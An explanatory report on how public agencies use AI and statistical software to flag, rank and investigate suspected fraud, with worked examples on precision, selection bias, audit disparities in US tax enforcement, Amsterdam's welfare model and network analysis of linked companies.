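# AI as an investigative tool and as an adjudicator in legal and regulatory enforcement

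## Investigating, charging and deciding a case

Public bodies that enforce the law, such as tax offices, health insurers, financial regulators and prosecutors, use artificial intelligence to search records for signs of wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine-learning tools to identify suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software that chooses which facilities to inspect. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, gives both examples and defines regulatory enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting noncompliance.

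Adjudication, which means applying law to the facts of a contested case with binding effect on the parties, usually belongs to a human official or a court. *AI in Regulation*, a short guide for regulators from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, likewise lets AI scan, sort and summarise but leaves people to weigh the evidence and apply the law. The ministry's longer guidance, *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), warns that decisions can "drift toward automation without anyone making a conscious choice". Spotting that drift requires some knowledge of how a case moves from first suspicion to penalty and what has to happen at each step.

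### A clinic under suspicion

Procedures differ between countries and agencies, but a full enforcement case has roughly seven stages: selection, inquiry, provisional measure, charge or notice, finding, sanction and appeal. Many cases end at the inquiry, and many never involve a provisional measure.

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic's monthly billing to a public health insurer jumps from about $40,000 to $130,000. The insurer's software compares the clinic with others of its size and produces a flag, an output that marks the clinic as worth a closer look. It may also produce a risk score, a number that ranks the clinic against others by the estimated likelihood of a violation. Because the insurer has far more flags than investigators, the next step is selection, in which someone chooses among the flags or simply starts at the top of the ranking.

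An investigator asks for appointment books, treatment notes and payroll records, and telephones some patients. At $65 a session, the new billing amounts to 2,000 sessions a month. If the clinic has three therapists working 21 days a month, each would have to treat about 32 patients a day, which would take sixteen hours at half an hour per patient. That would suggest the clinic billed for sessions that nobody attended. But if a practice across town closed in February and the clinic took on its patients and four of its therapists, seven therapists could do the same work in under seven hours a day each. The flag is consistent with both explanations, so it is a lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

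The insurer may stop paying the clinic during the inquiry. Such a burden, imposed before any finding, is called a provisional measure. Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, can suspend payments this way. For a small business with wages and rent to pay, two months without income can do more damage than the eventual fine.

If the investigator still believes that the clinic cheated, the agency issues a charge or notice. For formal hearings before US federal agencies, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) requires the notice to state the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, and "the matters of fact and law asserted". The agency must also give the parties a chance to submit facts, arguments and offers of settlement. After hearing both sides, a hearing officer or judge makes a finding, which is an official conclusion on whether a violation occurred. If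 there was a violation, the sanction may be repayment, a fine, exclusion from the insurance scheme or, in a criminal case, prison. On appeal, another body can reverse the finding or reduce the sanction.

### How much proof, and from whom

The agency tends to need more proof as the possible consequences for the clinic become more serious. To open a file, an investigator needs at most a reason for suspicion, and the jump in billing is enough. Probable cause, the US standard for an arrest warrant and for many charges, requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to think a violation likely enough to justify the warrant or charge. Most civil cases and many administrative ones require proof on the balance of probabilities (American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence), which means the violation must be more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable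 doubt, which courts generally decline to express as a percentage.

The sixteen-hour days, together with a payroll that lists only three therapists, might amount to probable cause. If patients also say they never attended, and the appointment book has matching gaps, that could prove the case on the balance of probabilities. For a fraud conviction, the prosecutor would normally also have to show that the owner knew the billing was false, because a clerk who enters the wrong billing code can produce the same figures. The flag adds little at these later stages. If four in ten flagged clinics are violators (a precision of 40%), a flagged clinic about which nothing else is known is still more likely innocent than guilty.

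The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a contested case the state normally bears it, so the clinic could say nothing at the hearing and still win. A payment freeze can reverse this burden. If the insurer holds the money until the clinic produces satisfactory records, the clinic has to prove its innocence to get paid.

### Keeping the investigator away from the judgment

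Someone who has spent months building a case has reasons to want it to succeed, and may read new evidence in a way that favours it. Investigators also learn things in private that the accused never gets to challenge. US deportation hearings once gave both prosecution and adjudication to a single "presiding inspector", who questioned the noncitizen, cross-examined the defence witnesses, presented the evidence for the charges, sometimes added a charge, and then drafted the proposed findings. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court held that this was contrary to the purpose of the APA, which Congress had passed partly to reduce the harm of combining the two roles.

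The APA separates investigators from decision-makers within the agency. Under section 554(d), as published by the National Archives, an employee or agent who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part or advise in the decision of that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. The official who presides over the evidence may not report to the investigators or consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. The rule has large exceptions. It applies only where a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing, and it does not cover initial licences, some disputes over utility rates, or the heads of the agency. A commission can therefore vote to bring a complaint and later vote on whether the complaint was right, as the court in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* observed of the Federal Trade Commission.

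The separation rule in section 554(d) also concerns what people do. If the deciding officer's file contains the risk score that first brought the clinic to the investigators' attention, part of the prosecution's case has reached the officer even though no investigator has advised anybody. The rule's wording does not obviously cover this, although other rules on what a decision may be based on might.

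The Constitution requires less separation between investigating and deciding a case than one might expect. *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a Wisconsin medical board that investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, at a closed hearing where his lawyer could be present but could not cross-examine witnesses. The board then planned a second, contested hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped it because the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It presumed that officials who adjudicate act with honesty and integrity, and it pointed out that judges who sign arrest warrants also preside at the trials. Probable cause and the final decision have "different bases and purposes", so a board can find probable cause and then clear the doctor after seeing more evidence, without contradicting itself.

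The Court said, however, that a serious due process question would arise if the initial view of the facts "as a practical or legal matter foreclosed fair and effective consideration" at the later hearing. The justices were thinking of a board that had already made up its mind, but a software-generated score that no hearing officer feels able to contradict would seem to raise the same problem.

Many bodies separate investigating and charging from deciding more than *Withrow* requires. While *Withrow* was still in the courts, the Wisconsin board began to assign each investigation to one member and keep the others out of it. In Minnesota, according to the law school Mitchell Hamline (2015), one state lawyer commonly represents the agency's staff in a licensing case while another advises the board that decides it. The constitutional position may not be entirely settled. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*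 (2016), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not sit in a case in which he had earlier made a critical decision as a prosecutor. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that this ruling raises a substantial question about that position.

### Judging a role by its effect

An agency has a motive to describe its work as investigation, because it owes people much less procedural protection when it investigates them than when it adjudicates their cases. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed the federal Civil Rights Commission to withhold the specific charges and the accusers' identities from people accused of discrimination, and to refuse them cross-examination, because the commission only found facts and did not adjudicate. If agencies could gain the same latitude just by calling their work investigation, they could easily avoid the protections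 of a hearing, so it is safer to define the roles by what they do. An output is investigative if it changes what officials look at next, and adjudicative if, unless someone intervenes, it changes what a person owes, receives or may do.

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) shows how such a test applies to a government order. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had concluded that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect their customers' location data, and it "assessed" penalties of about $57 million and $47 million without a jury. The companies argued that this violated their right to a jury trial. The Court disagreed, eight to one, because the orders did not oblige the companies to pay, despite their mandatory wording. The FCC cannot seize assets, and unpaid penalties accrue no interest. If a company ignores the order, the Department of Justice may sue within five years, but it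 must then prove the whole case to a jury, with no weight given to the FCC's findings. The Court contrasted this with the SEC penalties it had rejected in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), where the agency could garnish wages and no jury would have examined the underlying violation.

Justice Thomas noted in dissent that the orders said each company "IS LIABLE" and that payment "shall be made" within thirty days. Both companies paid under protest because they understood that a court would not review the orders until they did. The majority correctly describes the legal effect of such orders from now on. But two of the largest companies in the country treated a non-binding document as binding, and a small clinic would very likely do the same.

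Three practical questions help to identify a de facto decision, in which a software output settles the outcome in practice although a person formally decides. Statutes on automated decisions apply their own legal tests.

If no official acts after the software flags the clinic and the insurer's payments continue, the flag is only a lead. If the payments instead stop and stay stopped, the outcome is already in place, and any human role consists of undoing it.

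In the FCC's scheme, the government has to prove everything before it can collect. When the clinic has to disprove the flag to get paid, the software's output takes the place of evidence that the agency would otherwise have had to find.

Records, not statutes, can show how often review changes the result. A low rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers confirm 98 of every 100 freezes, the flags may be excellent, or the reviewers may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. To find out, the agency could have a second team decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the flags. It would also have to count the clinics that closed before anyone reviewed their cases. Karanicolas considers a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because human review is not always meaningful, and the Ministry for Regulation advises regulators to examine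 how their reviewers engage with the output as well as the output itself.

### How practitioners describe the division of labour

Officials who work with such tools mostly believe that the decision remains theirs. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the European Union about automatically detecting deceptive design, meaning web pages and apps that mislead users or push them into choices that benefit the seller. Three worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection agencies, and one each at a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation. The interviews, held between January and April 2025, lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Participants saw a short overview of three kinds of tool, from public "walls of shame" to systems built on large language models. The two researchers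 coded the transcripts separately and identified common themes together.

The practitioners described a process much like the clinic's. Enforcers first give guidance to businesses, then sweep a broad range of websites, screen the results and gather more information. If they establish a violation, they act against the business and later check that the change has lasted. The practitioners used software mainly in the early steps. A scanner can record that a shop displays "only two left", but it cannot check whether the claim is true, so someone has to demand the stock records. Even once the facts were established, matching a design to a particular article of law took legal judgment, which one official had found inefficient to automate. "The one who makes the decision is always the human," said a practitioner from a data protection agency, and none of the nine thought that legal proceedings could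 rest on tools alone.

The study is better evidence of how experienced people understand their work than of what happens in practice. Rossi and Parkin recruited participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and they did not measure how often anyone overruled a tool, so the study cannot settle the question about review. Some of the participants' doubts may also be out of date. They reported false flags from language models, which have improved a great deal since early 2025, and even then one official was surprised that a model had found more possible deceptive patterns than the staff had. The insistence on a traceable chain of evidence that a business can challenge in court does not depend on how good the model is.

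The interviews also suggest that AI tools can influence enforcement before any decision about guilt, by affecting which cases agencies pursue. Regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years", as a consumer protection official put it, so the effect of enforcement depends almost entirely on which few cases they choose. The same official worried that agencies might go after certain practices because "some tools may be easier to build than others". A firm whose misconduct is hard to detect automatically could then escape attention altogether, and applying the three questions to the cases an agency did open would not reveal this.

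## How software flags irregularities and ranks cases

Medicare pays more than a billion claims a year from over 1.4 million hospitals, doctors and suppliers, and staff check the medical records behind fewer than 1% of them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has therefore used software called the Fraud Prevention System to direct its investigators since 2011. In *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the types of model that CMS and its contractors run. Most enforcement software, in Medicare and elsewhere, uses one or more of five methods.

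### Five methods

A fixed rule compares records with a limit that a person wrote down. One Medicare rule flags providers who bill for more than 24 hours of care in a day. It takes a day's claims and returns yes or no, so anyone can check the answer. But rules are easy to evade once people know them, and the results depend heavily on whether hours are counted per therapist or per clinic. The physiotherapy clinic's sixteen-hour days would pass a 24-hour rule applied to each therapist. Applied to whole clinics, the same rule would flag any honest practice where four therapists each work seven hours.

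Spike detection compares a provider's latest monthly billing with its own history. The software calculates the provider's average monthly billing and its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, then measures how far the latest month is from the average. If a clinic used to bill $40,000 a month with a standard deviation of $5,000, a month of $130,000 is 18 standard deviations above its average, and almost any threshold would flag it. A provider who inflates its billing gradually can avoid detection, because billing that grows by 3% a month nearly triples in three years without any one month standing out. The method is better suited to "bust-out" schemes, in which fraudsters submit a huge volume of claims in a short time and collect what they can before anyone notices. Because of these schemes, CMS and some of its contractors began analysing claims before Medicare paid them, starting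 in 2023.

Peer comparison requires billing data from many similar providers. Suppose the median clinic in the region bills $15,000 a month per therapist. The suspected clinic has three therapists on file and bills about $43,000 for each, nearly three times the median. If the file had included the four therapists who joined from the practice across town, the figure would be about $18,600, which is unremarkable. An outdated staffing record could therefore produce the flag by itself. Because the comparison is relative, an agency that flags the top 1% will flag some clinics even in a year when all of them are honest, and where most clinics overbill, overbilling looks normal.

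Developers build a supervised risk score from past cases with known outcomes. For each case, they give the software a set of features, such as billing growth or sessions per patient, and a label that records whether investigators found a violation. The software adjusts the weight of each feature until past violators mostly score high and the others low. The developers test the model on cases they held back, then run it on new ones. Staff either investigate every case that scores above a threshold or work down the ranking. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used such a model since about 2022 on people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the department trained it on past fraudulent claims for advances, and staff review claims that score above the threshold.

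Unsupervised anomaly detection doesn't require the outcomes of past cases. One common technique, the isolation forest, picks a feature at random, splits the providers at a random value, and keeps splitting each group in the same way. An unusual provider ends up alone after three or four splits, while a typical one takes many more. The software repeats this many times with new random splits and bases each provider's anomaly score on the average number needed to isolate it. This can expose a scheme that no investigator has seen. It would also flag the only clinic in the state that treats severe burns, because the score measures how unusual a provider is, not whether it broke a rule.

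### From a provider's score to a contractor's case

The Fraud Prevention System assigns risk scores to providers and generally does not judge whether an individual claim is fraudulent. The scores go to five regional companies, the Unified Program Integrity Contractors, which investigate suspected fraud for CMS. Contractor staff use the scores to decide which leads to review first, and open a case if they suspect fraud. They may then interview patients, visit the premises or read medical records. CMS also sends the contractors an annual letter listing the schemes and services to concentrate on, so the ranking depends partly on policy as well as on predicted risk.

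The contractors also write their own models, some of which run daily. Medical coders and health professionals help design them, because a billing increase that looks suspicious to a statistician may be due to flu season. Other models compare the locations of providers and patients, or map relationships between providers. When a complaint about a provider arrives, contractor staff check whether the Fraud Prevention System has flagged the same name. A match is much more useful when the complaint came from a patient than when it came from another analyst who had noticed the same billing spike.

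CMS officials have noted that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim solely because of data analytics. The software's automatic controls reject claims that break coverage rules, regardless of fraud risk, and CMS reported that they stopped $207 million in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. But suspicious billing patterns can still lead CMS to suspend a provider's payments during an investigation, or to demand medical records before it pays. If the provider does not send the records in time, the claims can be denied automatically.

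The system's contribution is hard to determine. About 40% of the contractors' cases in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 involved it, as did 423 of 1,160 payment suspensions. But CMS counts a case as linked to the system whenever its information helped to develop the lead, even if that information made no material difference later. Of the $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments that CMS estimates it prevented, about $7 billion came from cancelling the enrolment of providers in cases without such a link. Most of that $7 billion concerned one scheme, in which 15 suppliers allegedly billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS does not count the contractors' own models as part of the system, so those models may have contributed much to that case even though it had no recorded link. GAO did not independently corroborate CMS's estimates.

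CMS tracks the leads from each model and the administrative actions that follow to decide whether to update or retire it. Contractors can formally request changes, and they discuss the models with CMS and its modelling contractor every month. Many updates add billing codes or services, because fraudsters change what they bill for once CMS detects a scheme. Administrative actions are a weak measure of a model's success, because a payment suspension requires only a credible allegation, which is much less than a finding. A model that triggers many suspensions would look effective even if investigators later cleared most of the providers. CMS would learn more from the share of flagged providers whose violations it eventually proved.

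As of early 2026, neither CMS nor the private insurers that GAO interviewed used generative AI to identify fraud. Some interviewees worried that it would produce biased or invented leads.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an agency runs its software over 100,000 cases, of which 1% involve a violation. This 1% is the base rate. The software flags 90% of the violations (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the cases without one (its specificity). Of the 1,000 violations it flags 900 and misses 100. Of the 99,000 other cases it flags 5%, or 4,950. Investigators therefore receive 5,850 flags, and only 900 of them are right, which gives a precision of about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

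precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Base rate is 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| Base rate is 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

Catching every violator would barely reduce the share of flags that are false, because the false flags come from the large honest majority. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful the software is. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software in the example is right in about 95% of cases, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right in about 99%.

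A precision of 15% can still be very good for choosing cases. Investigators would find about fifteen violations per hundred flagged files, compared with one per hundred if they chose files at random. If they have time for only 500 files and the scores rank cases well, they can review the 500 highest-scoring files and find violations at an even higher rate. Problems arise when someone later in the process treats the flag as evidence that the person committed a violation.

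To use the formula, an agency has to know the base rate, and often it does not. GAO notes that there is no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare. Precision also depends on what counts as a violation. The US earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low- and moderate-income workers, had an improper payment rate of 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. But many of those payments resulted from honest mistakes about complicated rules, so software that looks for errors will have much higher precision than software that looks for fraud, even if both flag the same people.

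### Learning from past investigations

An agency knows the outcomes only of cases it investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every score produced by supervised learning. Suppose inspectors have always distrusted home-care firms and rarely visited dentists. Their files will contain many home-care frauds and few dental ones, whatever the true rates. If the developers treat every uninvestigated dentist as honest, the model will rate dentists as low-risk. If they leave out uninvestigated cases, they train the model only on people who already looked suspicious, and its measured error rates may not hold for the general population.

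The error can then sustain itself. If 5% of clinics cheat in each of two districts, and the agency audits 80 clinics in the north and 20 in the south, it will find on average four cheats in the north and one in the south. A model that ranks districts by the number of cheats found will rate the north as four times as risky, so the next year the agency again does 80 of its 100 audits there and gets the same result. Each year adds data that seem to confirm the ranking. Dividing by the number of audits would fix this example, because both districts would show a rate of 5%. It would not help if the agency audited southern clinics only after a tip-off, because those clinics would be more likely to cheat than the average southern clinic.

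The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows such a loop in a diagram of a British benefits model, where an arrow carries the outcome of each review back to the algorithm. This feedback can correct some false flags, but not the violations that the model missed, because nobody reviews those.

Random audits break the loop because they produce outcomes for people whom neither the software nor an inspector suspected. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs such a programme, in which examiners check a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. The IRS samples some groups more heavily than others, so analysts weight the results to represent all taxpayers. An agency can use such a sample to estimate the base rate and find out what its software misses.

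Random audits burden people whom nobody has reason to suspect, and measuring rare violations requires many of them. With a 1% base rate, 2,000 random audits would find about 20 violations, and the estimated rate would still have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points either way. Even random audits find only what examiners can detect, which may not include cash income. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 2% of the returns the IRS audited for tax year 2014 came from the random programme, and uses the programme's results to investigate whether audits fall equally on Black and other taxpayers.

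### Race and the choice of target in US tax audits

The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. Because such estimates can distort a comparison, the researchers calculated lower and upper bounds for the gap. They then matched some of the taxpayers to government records of self-reported race, which supported the assumptions behind the bounds. The data covered about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014.

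In that year the IRS audited 0.54% of returns. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people. But among EITC claimants alone, the rate for Black taxpayers was still 2.9 to 4.4 times as high. The Tax Adviser reports the same result as shares, with Black taxpayers making 21% of the claims and receiving 43% of the audits.

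Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, since the selection is largely automated and the software has no information on race. Black claimants also did not owe more. When the researchers divided claimants into ten groups by amount of underreported tax, Black claimants had the higher audit rate in every group.

To find the cause, the researchers built selection algorithms with different targets and tested them on nearly 72,000 random audits, where the true amounts were known. Algorithms designed to find overclaimed refundable credits, which is the stated purpose of the main IRS programme for EITC claimants, selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others. The rate was lower than for others when the target was the largest total of underreported tax.

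Suppose a self-employed man hides so much income that he appears poor enough for the credit. He owes another $12,000, but only $3,000 of that is overclaimed credit. A woman owes $4,000, all of it credit she wrongly claimed for a child who lived elsewhere for most of the year. An algorithm that ranks cases only by overclaimed credit puts her first, although he owes three times as much. In the tax data, the people with the most hidden business income were disproportionately non-Black, while returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

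The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. It conducts about 70% of its audits by post, and an EITC audit takes an average of five hours to close, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Questions about business income take longer. Elzayn and colleagues found that switching to total underreported tax, while auditing the same number of EITC claimants, would uncover more unpaid tax but cost more per audit. An agency short of examiners could reasonably prefer the cheaper audits. But this is a policy choice about budgets and targets, and people who see only the ranking produced by the risk score cannot tell that it was made.

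The evidence that the objective matters is strong, because random audits show what each alternative would have found. The researchers are less certain about the prediction model. They think the available data, such as proxies for child custody, may predict errors less well for some groups than others, but they call this evidence suggestive, and the details of the IRS's model are confidential.

Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the Senate in May 2023 that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) reported that internal work had confirmed the general results and that it had made initial changes to how it selected EITC cases. Kiplinger's *IRS Promises Fewer Audits of Earned Income Tax Credit Claims* quotes the letter's promise of substantially fewer postal audits of certain refundable credits in fiscal year 2024. The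 agency also changed how its scoring used information about where children live and began piloting two alternative selection methods, according to the US Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). The subcommittee added that auditors and Congress were pushing for more audits of EITC claimants because of the credit's high rate of improper payments. Tests led the IRS to expect smaller disparities, but it would need to repeat the researchers' analysis on later tax years to know whether the gap had narrowed.

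### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam checked its Smart Check model for bias before the software affected anybody. The model was meant to identify welfare applications that warranted investigation, so that the city would investigate fewer applicants and find a real problem more often when it did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the project using code and data that the city disclosed to the journalists.

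Smart Check used 15 features of each application, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each feature contributed to a score. The city trained it on past investigations. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation worthy", though caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

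That mismatch matters because precision depends on the share of applications that merit investigation. For Dutch applicants, the journalists' figures imply that the first version flagged about 44% of the applications that merited investigation and about 26% of the rest. Precision was 60% because nearly half of the test cases merited investigation. If only 7% of applicants merited it and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 11%.

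The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. It chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. By other measures, flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong than flags on non-Dutch applicants (40% against 33%), but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were more likely to be flagged (44% against 26%).

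Both comparisons are correct, and the conflict between them follows from the formula. If two groups have different base rates, equal sensitivity and specificity will produce unequal precision, as the 1% and 10% rows of the table show. Better data can sometimes shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one measure must always increase it by another. But a city with an imperfect model still has to choose which kind of equality it wants.

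Amsterdam tried to repair the model by reweighting its training data. Among cases that had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. On the old applications, the reweighting nearly eliminated the gap by nationality. The city used the reweighted model on all new applications from June to August 2023. An employee still checked each flag, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

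In live use the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city shelved it in late November 2023. The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low for the real population, which would have been easy to fix. The journalists could not explain why the bias had changed direction.

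The caseworkers had been biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men, but the model screened every application during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare its results with theirs. If the city had left a random half of the applications to the caseworkers, it could have told whether the software made things worse or the mix of applicants had changed. The journalists relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The city decided to stop based on its own measurements, and without them the reversal could have gone unnoticed.

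### The Universal Credit test

Britain is now testing a selection model on Universal Credit, a much larger benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Department for Work and Pensions was trying out AI to identify claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that such a review checks whether a claimant is being paid too much or too little, and that it may also uncover fraud.

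On 9 October, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This reply is compatible with the test, because a review is formally an accuracy check, and an investigation can follow if a reviewer suspects fraud. But the reply included none of the outcome figures that outsiders would need to calculate precision or look for a gap like the one in US tax audits.

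The department's own fairness analyses give some reason to want those figures. According to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, they found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in the model for Universal Credit advances and several pilot tools. A disparity in flags does not prove that the flags are wrong, since rates of incorrect claims may differ between groups. Random reviews with published results would help to show whether the new model's flags are fair.

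### What selection costs an innocent person

In the worked example, 4,950 people who did nothing wrong have to answer questions so that the agency can find 900 who did. Some of them spend an hour going through receipts, but others depend on the money in question. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund until the audit ends, and Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits discourage people from claiming benefits to which they are entitled. In Britain, the department used to put flagged Universal Credit claims on hold. A senior official later told MPs that it no longer did so routinely, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

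Some innocent people also lose audits because they never reply. When a taxpayer misses the deadline in a postal audit, the IRS generally disallows the claim, even if the letter went to an old address or the taxpayer did not understand it. If the agency records these cases as successful audits and trains a model on them, the model will learn to select people who are unlikely to answer letters.

False flags are an added burden when they fall on the same people repeatedly. Models use features that change slowly, so the same honest people tend to score high each year, even after an investigator has cleared them. If false flags instead fell at random on 5% of honest people each year, about 40% of them would be flagged at least once in ten years. An agency can prevent much of the repetition by recording each clearance and leaving the person alone for a fixed time, provided its staff follow the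 rule.

The DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose first review ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. A complaints body found that the department had given her wrong advice about service charges. The department began another review less than three months later, apologised, restarted it in March 2026, and opened a third in November, again before six months had passed. Her doctor had warned officials that she was a suicide risk. Nothing indicates that AI selected her, and the first review did find an overpayment, so this is not a case of a false flag. The distress she describes came largely from the reviews themselves, and someone with correct records would have gone through the same process.

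## How network analysis links people, companies and payments

Software that scores each company separately can miss a scheme that divides its billing among several companies. GAO describes a Florida man whose criminal record barred him from enrolling in Medicare. He paid other people to pose as the owners of five medical equipment suppliers that he ran himself. Each supplier might look ordinary compared with its peers. Network analysis looks for details that records share, such as a bank account, an address or a doctor. CMS and its contractors use a form of it called peer network mapping, which GAO says can reveal collusion between a provider who refers patients and another who bills for them.

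### Turning records into a graph

An investigative graph consists of nodes, such as people, companies or accounts, and edges, which are the relationships between them. Suppose investigators know that Alder Supplies billed for wheelchairs it never delivered. They search the enrolment file for companies connected to it and find these six records:

| Company | Owner on file | Bank account | Address |
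|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | M. Ortiz | 118 | 3 Quay Street |
| Birch | L. Novak | 118 | 90 Mill Road |
| Cedar | P. Hahn | 118 | 12 Park Avenue, suite 210 |
| Dogwood | R. Sato | 552 | 12 Park Avenue, suite 340 |
| Elm | R. Sato | 701 | 7 Dock Lane |
| Fir | Ryo Sato | 936 | 55 Hill Road |

If each company is a node, the shared bank account creates three edges, joining Alder, Birch and Cedar to one another. The building on Park Avenue adds an edge between Cedar and Dogwood. If R. Sato and Ryo Sato are the same person, three more edges join Dogwood, Elm and Fir to one another.

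Deciding whether two records refer to the same person is called entity resolution. The software usually begins by standardising the records, so that "St." and "Street" match, then compares pairs of records on details such as name, date of birth and tax number. Agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one. If the total score passes a threshold, the software treats the two records as one person. A strict threshold misses fraudsters who vary the spelling of their names, while a loose one merges the records of different people. With only an initial and a surname, any answer about Fir's owner is a guess.

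A correct match can also mean little, because honest companies share office buildings, accountants and mail services. Analysts therefore often ignore an address that hundreds of companies use, or give it less weight. But some shared addresses do point to fraud. One Medicare contractor told GAO of hospices that existed only on paper and had enrolled at the same address under different suite numbers, much like Cedar and Dogwood.

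### Why small matching errors produce many false links

A file of 10,000 firms contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If the software wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 100,000, it creates about 500 false links, which could affect as many as 1,000 firms. If the file also holds 300 genuine matches and the software finds them all, 500 of its 800 links are still wrong. Doubling the file to 20,000 firms quadruples the number of pairs, so the same error rate produces about 2,000 false links.

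Developers often reduce the number of comparisons by comparing only records that share a detail, such as a postcode. If the 10,000 firms fall into 100 postcodes of equal size, about 495,000 pairs remain, and the same error rate would produce five false links. The real number would be higher, because firms in the same postcode resemble each other more than random pairs do. This shortcut would also miss the connection between Elm and Fir if they are in different postcodes. Developers can run the comparison again with another shared detail, such as a telephone number, but each new round brings back some false links.

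Many systems also chain their matches. If record A matches B, and B matches C, these systems merge all three, even when A and C look nothing alike.

### What the software calculates

The simplest calculation finds connected groups, which are sets of nodes linked by edges, either directly or through other nodes. All six suppliers form one group, so a search that starts from Alder reaches Fir, although the two have nothing in common. In a large file, a few widely shared addresses can connect thousands of companies this way.

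Centrality measures how important a node's position is. By the simplest measure, the number of edges, Cedar and Dogwood lead with three each. Another measure, betweenness, counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. Cedar and Dogwood each lie on six such routes and the other companies on none. They rank highest only because they rent suites in the same building, but an analyst who saw only the scores might suspect that they run the scheme. A false link between two otherwise separate groups also raises the scores of the nodes it joins, so investigators would do well to check the connecting links before drawing conclusions from a high betweenness score.

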